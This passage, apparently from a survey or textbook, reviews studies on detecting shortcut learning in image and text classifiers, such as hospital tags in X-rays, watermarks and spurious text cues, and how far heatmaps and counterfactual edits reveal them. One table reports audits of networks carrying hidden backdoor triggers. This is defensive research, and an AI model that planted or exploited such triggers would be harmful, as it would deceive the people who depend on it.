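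A large effect can mislead too, because the altered image may be unlike any image in the training data. If the analyst hides the tag under a black rectangle, the model's output may change because of the rectangle rather than the missing tag. Covering an equal area elsewhere in the image is a simple control.

A drop in accuracy on external data is harder to interpret. The new hospital may have different tagging habits, but it may also have sicker patients, another scanner or a different definition of the disease. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cause matters for a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault has replaced some counts with zeros, which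 doesn't affect whether they leave. One method of estimating the model's F1 score without new labels assumes that the customers have changed. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when they had and by 0.16 when the database was at fault. A method with the opposite assumption was off by 0.05 after the database fault and by 0.41 after the change in behaviour.

| Altering the feature changes predictions | Accuracy falls on external data | Reasonable interpretation |
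|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the feature, which may explain some or all of the loss |
| Yes | No | The model uses the feature, but the new source may share the same accident |
| No | Yes | Look for another shortcut, or for differences in patients, equipment or labels |
| No | No | No sign of trouble at this source, though a third one may differ |

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

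*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues cited. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

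Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined data, about nine in ten images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of those without it. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network could easily do this, since one trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images. Heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place a metal token to mark the side of the body.

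A pneumonia model trained on both collections scored 0.931 on held-back images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana score is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of the images there, roughly 38, showed pneumonia, but sampling error is not a plausible explanation for the drop. The external score was significantly lower than the internal score in three of five comparisons.

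The drop alone doesn't show that the model was recognising hospitals. Zech and colleagues tested this by training on sets of images that differed only in the pneumonia rates at the two sites. With equal rates, performance held up in Indiana. When one site had ten times the rate of the other, the internal score rose but the Indiana score didn't. This is much better evidence than the external score alone, because the experiment changes only the suspected cause.

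It still doesn't single out the metal token. If a network can recognise a hospital from the token, the contrast or the cropping, it can still use the contrast and the cropping after the token is erased. Zech and colleagues acknowledge they could not fully assess which other factors contributed to the differences between hospitals.

### COVID-19 and the limits of an external test

Shortcuts were even easier for early COVID-19 models to learn, because developers often took all their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) assembled two such datasets. One combined COVID-19 images from a public online repository with older NIH images. The other combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC of about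 0.99 on held-back images from the same dataset, but below 0.8 on the other.

The researchers used two kinds of image to look for the reason. Heatmaps often highlighted the lungs, but also text markers, the edges of the image and the area around the shoulders. The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse, while changing as little as possible. The altered X-rays differed from the originals in the markers and the brightness of the borders, as well as in the lungs.

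Generated pairs can show a diffuse difference, such as overall brightness, that has no clear location in a heatmap. But this kind of generator learns how two collections differ, and the classifier may not use all of those differences. The researchers therefore also edited X-rays directly, for example by swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative image, and found that the classifier's output changed.

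A good score on outside data doesn't prove that a model relies on signs of disease. Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed and the others standing up. A model that relies on the position of the shoulders would do well at both hospitals but fail at a clinic where everyone stands. An external test exposes a shortcut only if the connection the shortcut relies on is absent from the outside data, so a hospital with different practices is a better choice than the one whose data is easiest to get.

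### A baseball next to a whale

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) started from pictures of a model's internal features instead of a heatmap. Their *Activation Atlas* collects an image network's internal activations at one random position in each of a million photographs and arranges them on a two-dimensional map so that similar activations lie close together. It then divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell, and generates a picture for each average that would produce roughly the same activations. Analysts can filter these pictures to show those that push the network towards a particular class.

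One of these images for "great white shark" looked like a baseball, perhaps because red stitching on white leather resembles a shark's mouth. The researchers guessed that a baseball might therefore make the network more likely to answer "great white shark". When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark".

Adding the baseball is a clean test of the guess, because nobody would expect the result without having seen the atlas. It is weaker evidence about failures in use, because few photographs of whales contain a baseball, and we can't tell from a successful example how often the trick works at other sizes and positions. Finding that a model relies on a hospital tag is more worrying, because tags appear on ordinary X-rays.

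### Mapping several shortcuts in medical images

Medical researchers have since tried to automate the comparison of heatmaps. OSCAR, a method from 2025, averages the comparison over a whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the images separate and sorts them into groups.

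Their chest X-ray experiment uses CheXpert, a large public collection. The task was to detect pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex. They deliberately chose the training images so that 90% of those with effusion came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. The method works as follows:

1. Train three models: the model under suspicion, a reference model trained on data where sex and effusion are unrelated, and a model that predicts sex from the same balanced data.
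2. Make a heatmap from each model for every test image, divide it into a grid, and rank the cells by importance.
3. Measure how far the suspect model and the sex model agree on the ranking, after removing what the reference model explains.
4. Repeat the comparison with the roles of the sex model and the reference model exchanged, to find the areas that belong to the real task.
5. Sort the images into eight groups with similar patterns and have a person inspect typical examples.

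If u, v and w are the rankings from the suspect, sex and reference models, the score in step 3 is

shortcut score = corr(u − û(w), v − v̂(w)),

where û(w) and v̂(w) are the best straight-line predictions of u and v from w. A high score means that the suspect model and the sex model emphasise the same areas more than the reference model would lead one to expect.

On the balanced test images, the suspect model's accuracy differed by 37 to 41 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis, compared with 10 to 12 points for the reference model. As hoped, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, and the task maps highlighted the lungs. But a coloured area in a shortcut map isn't necessarily one that the suspect model relied on, because a cell also counts towards the shortcut score if both models rank it unexpectedly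 low.

Achara and colleagues then masked an eighth of the cells in each image and measured the change in accuracy. They did this with a coarse grid and repeated the test with a finer one:

| Network and grid | Shortcut areas masked | Task areas masked | Random areas masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 16 × 16 | +1.1 points | −11.3 points | −6.5 points |
| ResNet-50, 16 × 16 | +0.5 points | −4.0 points | −1.5 points |
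| Vision transformer, 56 × 56 | +0.7 points | −11.4 points | −10.6 points |
| ResNet-50, 56 × 56 | +1.0 points | −5.1 points | −9.5 points |

With the coarse grid, the results fit the maps well. With the finer grid, random masking hurt the ResNet almost twice as much as masking the areas it supposedly needs. Hundreds of small squares scattered over an X-ray probably disturb the network whatever they cover. Without the random masks for comparison, an analyst would have taken the 5.1-point loss from masking the supposedly needed areas as evidence that they matter. Achara and colleagues also warn that masking can shift the data and that these tests aren't conclusive.

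The groups can help an expert decide which images to look at, though a simpler ranking finds slightly more errors. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the labelled test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained 57% of the transformer's errors and 40% of the ResNet's, compared with the 20% expected in a random fifth. When images were ranked instead by how little the suspect model agreed with the reference model, the riskiest fifth contained 61% and 43%. The groups are therefore more useful for seeing what kinds of pattern occur than for finding errors.

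The method also has trouble with shortcuts that aren't confined to one part of the image. In tissue slides from different medical centres, the staining and the scanner's colours reveal the centre. Masking the supposed shortcut areas in these slides lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 points and widened the gap between groups.

The main limitation for a hospital is that somebody must already suspect that the model relies on sex, the scanner or the source, and must have that attribute recorded for enough images to train two extra models. Achara and colleagues suggest using other tools to find possible shortcuts and then checking them one at a time. Because they created the correlations themselves, their results don't show how common such shortcuts are in medical models.

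### Generating the altered images automatically

Editing images by hand is slow and tests only the features someone has thought to change. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which makes the alterations with an image generator, StyleGAN. StyleGAN builds a picture from thousands of numerical settings, many of which each control one recognisable property, such as the height of the eyebrows. Detect generates a face, calculates which settings affect the classifier most, and changes them one at a time. If the classifier's raw score falls by more than 40%, Detect uses a model that can interpret images to compare the two versions and assess whether the property that matters for the task has changed. If that property hasn't changed, Detect labels the altered feature spurious.

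The main test used two networks that decide whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. Both were right more than 99% of the time. Detect looked for features that affected more than one of 88 generated faces:

| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Large effects from changes to the glasses | 329 | 55 |
| Large effects from other changes | 86 | 113 |

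The ResNet's irrelevant features included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, while the transformer reacted more to lighting and the shape of the face. Chen and colleagues conclude that the transformer depends more on spurious features, but the counts support this only weakly. The two models' numbers of irrelevant effects differ by less than a third, and most of the contrast comes from the transformer having fewer relevant ones. Counting only recurring features also removed 356 of the transformer's 524 large effects but only 133 of the ResNet's 548.

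Their definition of "spurious" also covers more than shortcuts. A network that is less certain about unusual frames may just have been trained on few of them. To call frame style a shortcut, we would also need to know that it is correlated with the label in the collected data and that this correlation doesn't hold elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups, using their own implementation of SpRAy because no official code was available. It suggested nine groups, but on a t-SNE map the heatmaps mostly formed a continuous cloud, and those in the groups they inspected repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses. Someone looking at these heatmaps couldn't tell whether the network was using the glasses or the eyebrows just above them, but could find out by altering only the eyebrows.

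That is an advantage, but the comparison doesn't establish that Detect finds more shortcuts in general. Nobody knew in advance which spurious features the networks used, so the two methods couldn't be given a common score, and the researchers judged SpRAy's groups by looking at them. SpRAy would have been better suited to finding a small mark in a fixed corner, and Detect might never test for such a mark if its generator rarely draws it.

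The generator also can't always change one thing at a time. When an edit clearly alters the glasses and slightly alters the eyebrows, the researchers count the effect as relevant, which could hide a spurious contribution from the eyebrows. They note that general-purpose models can't reliably judge relevance in fields such as medicine. For a chest X-ray, a radiologist would have to decide whether an edit had changed the diagnosis.

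### Testing a cue where it points to the wrong answer

The test results provide some evidence before anyone edits an input. At the invented hospital, a test set of 1,000 images includes 500 of healthy people, 50 of whom have a tag. A model that uses the tag rule labels all 50 of them ill and none of the other 450, while a model that uses the sign rule labels about 15% of each group ill. Because everyone in this comparison is healthy, the real association between tag and illness can't explain a difference between the two groups.

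*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this idea to screen cues in text. In its main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a standard training collection for this task, words such as "not" and "never" are more common when the second sentence contradicts the first. A model can learn to predict contradiction from these words, and will then tend to fail on a pair such as "The shop was open all day" and "The shop did not close at noon", where the second sentence contains "not" but follows from the first.

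A language model read 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposed 625 possible cues. It wrote each one as a short piece of code, so that a computer could check for it in every text. Statistical tests and the removal of near-duplicates reduced the list to ten. For a cue b associated with label k, the screening then looks at

P(model predicts k | b is present, true label is not k)

and checks whether it is higher than the rate at which the model predicts k when the cue is absent. All ten cues passed on both of the models tested, BERT and RoBERTa.

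Passing doesn't prove that the model uses the cue, since something else may occur with it. For example, if healthy patients on the ward with the tags often have old scars that resemble the sign of illness, a model that ignores the tags will still call more of them ill. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had one language model rewrite the texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and had another check the results. They counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01. Nine of the ten cues met this criterion on BERT, but only six did on RoBERTa.

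The cue that failed on both models had the strongest association with its label in the data. It was "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. This is a useful warning against inferring a model's rule from its training data, but it is better to call the result undecided. Only 27 edited examples of the cue were available. The average drop was 7.4 points, larger than for two cues that passed on BERT, and by the paper's own calculation the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

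A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the cue. But when a text contained several cues, the editor usually removed them together, so the measured effect of each cue is an upper limit. Removing an overlap in wording also means rewriting much of a sentence, which can change more than the overlap.

An experiment on film reviews shows why a person still has to interpret the results. Removing words such as "terrible" while preserving the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test correctly rules out legitimate evidence as a shortcut. But the model may have found the same sentiment in the rest of the review, just as a model that uses both the tag and the sign would still find the sign after someone erased the tag.

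In online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points, and removing the names of religious or ethnic groups lowered it by about 43 to 52 points. UNMASK listed insults among its spurious cues, but an insult, unlike the name of a religion, is a reasonable sign of a toxic comment. UNMASK can't distinguish the two kinds of cue by the size of their effect, which is large for both.

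HANS, a separate test collection in which shared wording often points to the wrong answer, provides an outside check. BERT scored about 52% on it, close to guessing. After the best repair based on the confirmed cues, it scored 65%, while its score on ordinary test data fell by just over one point. The cues therefore explain part of BERT's failure on HANS, but much of that failure remained after the repair.

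### What to do first, and what it costs

It makes sense to start with comparisons that need no new data. Someone records whether each labelled test image contains the suspected feature, and the analyst compares predictions for images with and without it that share the same true label. If the predictions differ, the next step is to alter the feature in the images. A test on outside data should follow even if the alterations reveal nothing, because altering images can only test features that a person or program has proposed.

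| Step | Labels | Images or texts | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare existing test cases with and without the feature | Existing diagnoses, plus a note of whether the feature is present | None new | Little, if the feature is easy to recognise |
| Add and remove the feature, with similar edits elsewhere as a control | No new diagnoses | Altered copies, from a few dozen to a few hundred | Checking that the edits leave the diagnosis unchanged |
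| Score the model on external data | New diagnoses or later outcomes | A new collection, preferably from a place with different habits | Usually the most, especially if specialists must make the diagnoses |
| Look for the cause of any loss | Often the same external labels | Altered external images, or training sets with the suspected connection removed | Doctors and the people who know how each source recorded its data |

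Automated text editing is now cheap. One full run of UNMASK on the sentence task cost $9.54 in language model fees, including $6.89 to generate the edits. This doesn't include the computers used to train the classifiers or the time a reviewer spent checking 100 edits. Medical images cost more to alter because a general-purpose model can't replace the radiologist.

Labeling outside data can take far more work when a disease is rare. If a model detects about 85% of cases, measuring that share to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 ill patients. At Indiana's rate of 1%, a hospital would have to label about 20,000 randomly chosen X-rays to find that many. It could reduce the work by searching written reports for likely cases, but the reports may miss mild cases, which would make the model look better than it is.

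## Experiments with deliberately planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether heatmaps reveal a shortcut by planting one. They add a spurious feature to the training data, confirm that the resulting model relies on it, and compare its heatmaps with those of a normal model. If the heatmaps look alike, even an expert can't use them to tell which model relies on the shortcut.

### A tag that means "before puberty"

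In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth. They pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto the training images of the pre-puberty stage. In other versions they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

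Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that a network learns it, so they measured each network's reliance with a spurious score. For a planted feature and the class j that it goes with,

score = P(model predicts j once the feature is added | it did not predict j before).

If the researchers add the tag to 100 images that the network had assigned to other stages, and the network then assigns 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. They counted a network as reliant on the feature if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. A network that follows the tag about half the time fits neither group, although such partial reliance may be common in practice.

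Three measures then compare heatmaps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map that colours only the tag | Someone who looks at tagged images can see the shortcut |
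| Unknown signal ("cause for concern") | Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | Someone who has only untagged images gets no warning |
| False alarm | Shortcut model and normal model, both on tagged images | Someone may wrongly suspect the normal model |

The table below gives the results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network.

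| Planted feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

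With tagged images, the heatmaps highlighted the tag, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for stripes. The blur was much harder to see in the heatmaps, even when the researchers knew about it. The exact blur figures deserve some caution because another table in the paper's appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for the same X-rays, under a measure the table doesn't define.

The false alarms are more troubling. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal map that colours only the tag. For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched this ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of the model that used the tag (0.71), so someone who saw a highlighted tag in those maps could tell almost nothing about which model had the flaw.

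The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a viewer who has only untagged images cannot reliably detect the shortcut from the heatmaps. The two models' heatmaps did differ, since a similarity of 0.37 is weak by the paper's own scale. But two normal networks with different random starting weights may also produce different heatmaps, and the measure has no baseline for that. An engineer who receives a single finished model also has no normal counterpart to compare it with.

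Adebayo and colleagues tested two alternatives to heatmaps. The first, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, much as ESCAPE does. It raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the shortcut models and the normal ones. The second alternative cuts images into segments to propose concepts automatically, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

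The other alternative ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, a shortcut model's ranking contained more tagged training images, which is a useful clue. But all of those images belonged to the pre-puberty class, so a developer who checked only whether the most influential images had the right label would have become more confident in the flawed model. As with heatmaps, the developer has to start from a tagged image and notice the tag.

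### A random heatmap with a good score

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that these measures score explanation methods poorly. They invented a perfect heatmap method and one that produces pure noise, and applied both to a simple task with pictures of hearts and ovals. On the known-signal measure, the perfect method scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, both methods scored between 0.99 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found that random images have a similarity close to zero, so a threshold such as 0.75 doesn't carry over from one experimental set-up to another.

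Their own score replaces the viewer with a classifier, a second machine-learning model that takes an explanation and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one. For each planted feature, they trained 100 models of each kind, then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Random guessing would give 50%. The noise scored 51.2% and the perfect method 82.3%. Even the perfect method can't reach 100%, because the correct heatmap for an untagged image from the other class is the same for both kinds of model.

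The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of explanation, the lowest average loss any classifier can reach, in bits, is

minimum loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, the square of the distance that dashi uses to compare batches of data. Identical sets give a loss of 1 bit, and sets with no overlap give 0. Real classifiers often fall short of the minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

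The researchers then scored integrated gradients, a ranking of influential training examples, and a method that extracts concepts. The images came from two collections of computer-generated shapes. The planted features were a square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image.

| Collection and planted feature | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
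| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every figure is above 50%, so all three kinds of explanation contained some information about the flaw. The 3dshapes heatmaps stand out because the classifier was right at least 98% of the time even on images that lacked the planted feature and came from classes never paired with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those heatmaps that a person might use to detect the flaw.

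This result conflicts with the earlier finding less than it may seem to. The classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly the flaw it was meant to detect, so the flaw was unknown only in the sense that some of the images didn't contain it. The classifier may also have picked up any other consistent difference between the two ways of training the models. A hospital with one model and no examples of the flaw can't train such a classifier. The experiment shows that heatmaps can contain evidence of a shortcut. A developer could perhaps use that evidence by building a library of flawed models, but only for flaws that somebody has anticipated.

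### Twenty-four abnormal networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, supply the baseline that the comparison on untagged images lacked. They trained 12 reference networks, all ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones. For a given image, let z be the abnormal network's visualisation and z₁ to z₁₂ the reference networks' visualisations. The anomaly score is

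A = [average of d(z, zᵢ) over the references] / [average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of references],

where d measures how different two pictures look, using a neural network whose judgements agree well with people's. If the reference pictures are 0.20 apart on average and the abnormal network's picture is 0.30 from them, the score is 1.5. A method detects a network if its average score over 50 random photographs is higher than that of every reference network.

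They tested four heatmap methods as well as caricatures, generated pictures that exaggerate what one layer of a network responds to in an image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from guided backpropagation. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

| What was unusual in training | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
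|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Images redrawn in artistic styles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Images altered to fool the network | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Hidden trigger (backdoor) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on the image | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faces blurred | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

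The methods did well on the first three rows, where the abnormality is obvious. Most of those networks also have noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so a developer could tell that something is wrong without a visualisation. The other networks have subtler abnormalities, and most of them score about as well as a normal network.

Of the planted flaws, the printed class number is most like a hospital tag. Integrated gradients detected all four networks with this flaw but only one of the six with a backdoor, while the caricatures did the reverse. A developer who didn't know which flaw to expect wouldn't know which method to choose. No method detected the network trained on blurred faces or any of those with a missing class. When Denain and Steinhardt measured visual difference with two other networks, the methods made a few detections among these flawed networks, but none became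 reliable.

The missing classes were hard to detect partly because the sampled photographs rarely included them. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random sample of 50 photographs has only about a 5% chance of including one from a particular class. But the missing classes were still hard to detect when relevant photographs were included. In a separate test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the abnormal network should behave differently, and used AUC to measure whether the second group had higher anomaly scores. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For the missing classes, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 0.7. All four heatmap methods detected images with a backdoor trigger with AUCs of at least 0.94, but Grad-CAM was close to guessing on the printed class numbers.

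Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy. Real models differ in much more than their random seed, which would make an abnormal one harder to spot. The tests therefore provide strong evidence against a method that fails them, but only weak evidence for one that passes.

### A useful feature that predicts nothing

A highlighted feature can be a shortcut, a false alarm, or a suppressor. A suppressor is not associated with the label but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

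Consider an X-ray in which a disease makes one patch of the lung brighter by 1 unit, while the scanner brightens the whole image by a random amount between 0 and 10. Let x₁ be the brightness of the lung patch and x₂ that of an empty corner:

x₁ = signal + noise,

x₂ = noise.

The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which leaves exactly the signal. If the lung patch measures 7 and the corner 6, the patient is ill. The corner alone carries no information about the disease, because its brightness has the same distribution in ill and healthy patients. But without it, the best rule based on the lung patch is right only 55% of the time if half the patients are ill.

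A gradient map would give the lung and the empty corner equal importance, since changing either by 1 changes the result by 1. A doctor who saw this map would probably suspect a shortcut, but removing the corner would ruin a perfect model. Erasing the corner as a test would change the predictions whether it was a suppressor or a shortcut, so the doctor couldn't use that test to distinguish them. The doctor could instead compare the corner's brightness in ill and healthy patients. There would be no difference, but the same comparison for the tag at the invented hospital would show a large one.

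A suppressor can still cause errors later. If a new scanner makes every corner black, x₂ is always 0 and the rule classifies nearly everyone as ill. The doctor would then be right to worry about the corner, even though the corner never predicted the disease.

### The same watermark in three training sets

In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested whether heatmaps highlight a feature because the model has learned that it is informative. The alternatives were that heatmaps highlight suppressors, or features that are new to the model, or whatever stands out in the picture. The researchers chose a watermark as the feature because of the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues had made famous.

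The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In one, a translucent watermark, consisting of a logo and some lettering, appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it spuriously predicted "dog". In the balanced version, the watermark appeared on half the images of each animal and predicted nothing. The last version had no watermarks. For each version, the researchers trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starting points per split. The table shows the average AUC (also called AUROC) for telling dogs from cats.

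| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row learned the shortcut. They did best of all on data like their training data, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The balanced networks did equally well everywhere.

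The researchers then made two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and produced heatmaps of both with five methods. They used two variants of LRP, integrated gradients, a related method called gradient SHAP, and deconvolution, an older method that passes signals back through the network. To measure how much a heatmap emphasised the watermark, they computed its relative importance:

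RIW = (average importance of the watermark's pixels) / (average importance of all pixels).

Importance here is an absolute value, so evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat" both count. The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark receives about 24% of the total importance.

With the watermark present, the RIW was typically around 2. Without it, the same area had an RIW of around 1. This was true of all three kinds of network, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained, as a percentage:

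| Heatmap method | Watermark present or absent in the test image | Watermark informative or balanced in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP, ε variant | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ variant | 54% | 3% |

The left column covers all three kinds of network, and the right column compares the shortcut networks with the balanced ones. The RIW was consistently a little higher for the shortcut networks, and with so many images the difference was highly significant. But it was far too small to help anyone tell from a heatmap whether the network relied on the watermark.

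A simple edge-detection filter, which marks sharp edges in a photograph without using any network, also gave the watermark extra importance. The watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation in the filter's output. The heatmaps therefore behaved much like the filter.

Training made more difference when the comparison included networks that had never seen a watermark. These networks gave the watermark the highest importance of all, and whether a network had seen watermarks in training explained up to 33% of the variation in importance. This fits the idea that features new to a network receive more importance. A developer would want the opposite, since these networks had no opportunity to learn the shortcut. The balanced networks might have used the watermark to remove its effect from the animal underneath, but such suppression explains little here, because they gave the watermark less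 importance than the networks that had never seen it.

### Reversing the colours and changing the lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour coding reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest pixels and 0 for the brightest. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But the ε variant of LRP and gradient SHAP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, as did integrated gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and the αβ variant of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance.

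Integrated gradients give little importance to pixels whose values are close to those in the blank comparison image. If that image is all zeros, this helps explain the reversal, because a bright watermark has high values under the usual coding but values near zero under the reversed coding. The ε variant of LRP has a similar weakness because it multiplies by the input values. A developer could therefore make the same watermark look important or unimportant by changing how the computer stores brightness.

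A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. To plant a shortcut, the researchers darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUC of 0.97 on similar ones but only 0.64 when dark and bright pictures were equally common in both classes. The heatmaps now had three channels, for hue, lightness and saturation, and the researchers measured the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average of all three.

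In the planted data, darkness predicted "animal" exactly as well as brightness predicted "vehicle", so heatmaps that reflected what the networks had learned should have treated both changes alike. Instead, four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever data the networks had learned from. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved as desired. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both kinds of altered picture, but only for the networks that had learned the shortcut. In the watermark study, however, it did no better than the others.

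### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues used one standard network design in each study, default settings for the heatmaps, and features that were easy to see. Other designs or settings might do better. They chose not to tune the settings because tuning would require knowing the right answer in advance, and a developer searching for an unknown flaw doesn't know it. They also didn't control how informative the cats and dogs were, so in some images the animals may have received as much importance as the watermark.

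Using absolute values may hide a real difference between the networks. The watermark should consistently count as evidence for "dog" in a shortcut network, whereas in a balanced network its pixels might push the score in both directions and largely cancel out. A heatmap with separate colours for positive and negative evidence could show this difference, but the RIW can't.

The percentages also combine images with and without the watermark, which dilutes any effect of training that appears only when the watermark is present. But when Clark and colleagues plotted the watermarked images separately, the shortcut and balanced networks were still hard to tell apart with every method except the αβ variant of LRP.

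Some of the highlighted watermarks may also have affected the prediction. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 when most of the dog images had a watermark, so the watermark probably disturbed them. A heatmap that highlights the watermark may correctly show what influenced the score for that image, but it would mislead a developer who took it as evidence that the network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs. The table of AUCs was much more useful than the heatmaps for detecting that association, because it immediately separated the shortcut networks from the balanced ones.

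Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes with heatmaps, including the horse photographs. The horse case rests on more evidence than a highlighted watermark. If heatmaps showed only conspicuous features, both models' heatmaps should have highlighted the watermark, but only the older model's did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models were of very different types and the researchers used different variants of LRP for them. More importantly, the erasing test also indicated that the older model relied on the watermark, and its result doesn't depend on any heatmap.

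### When the exceptions are rare

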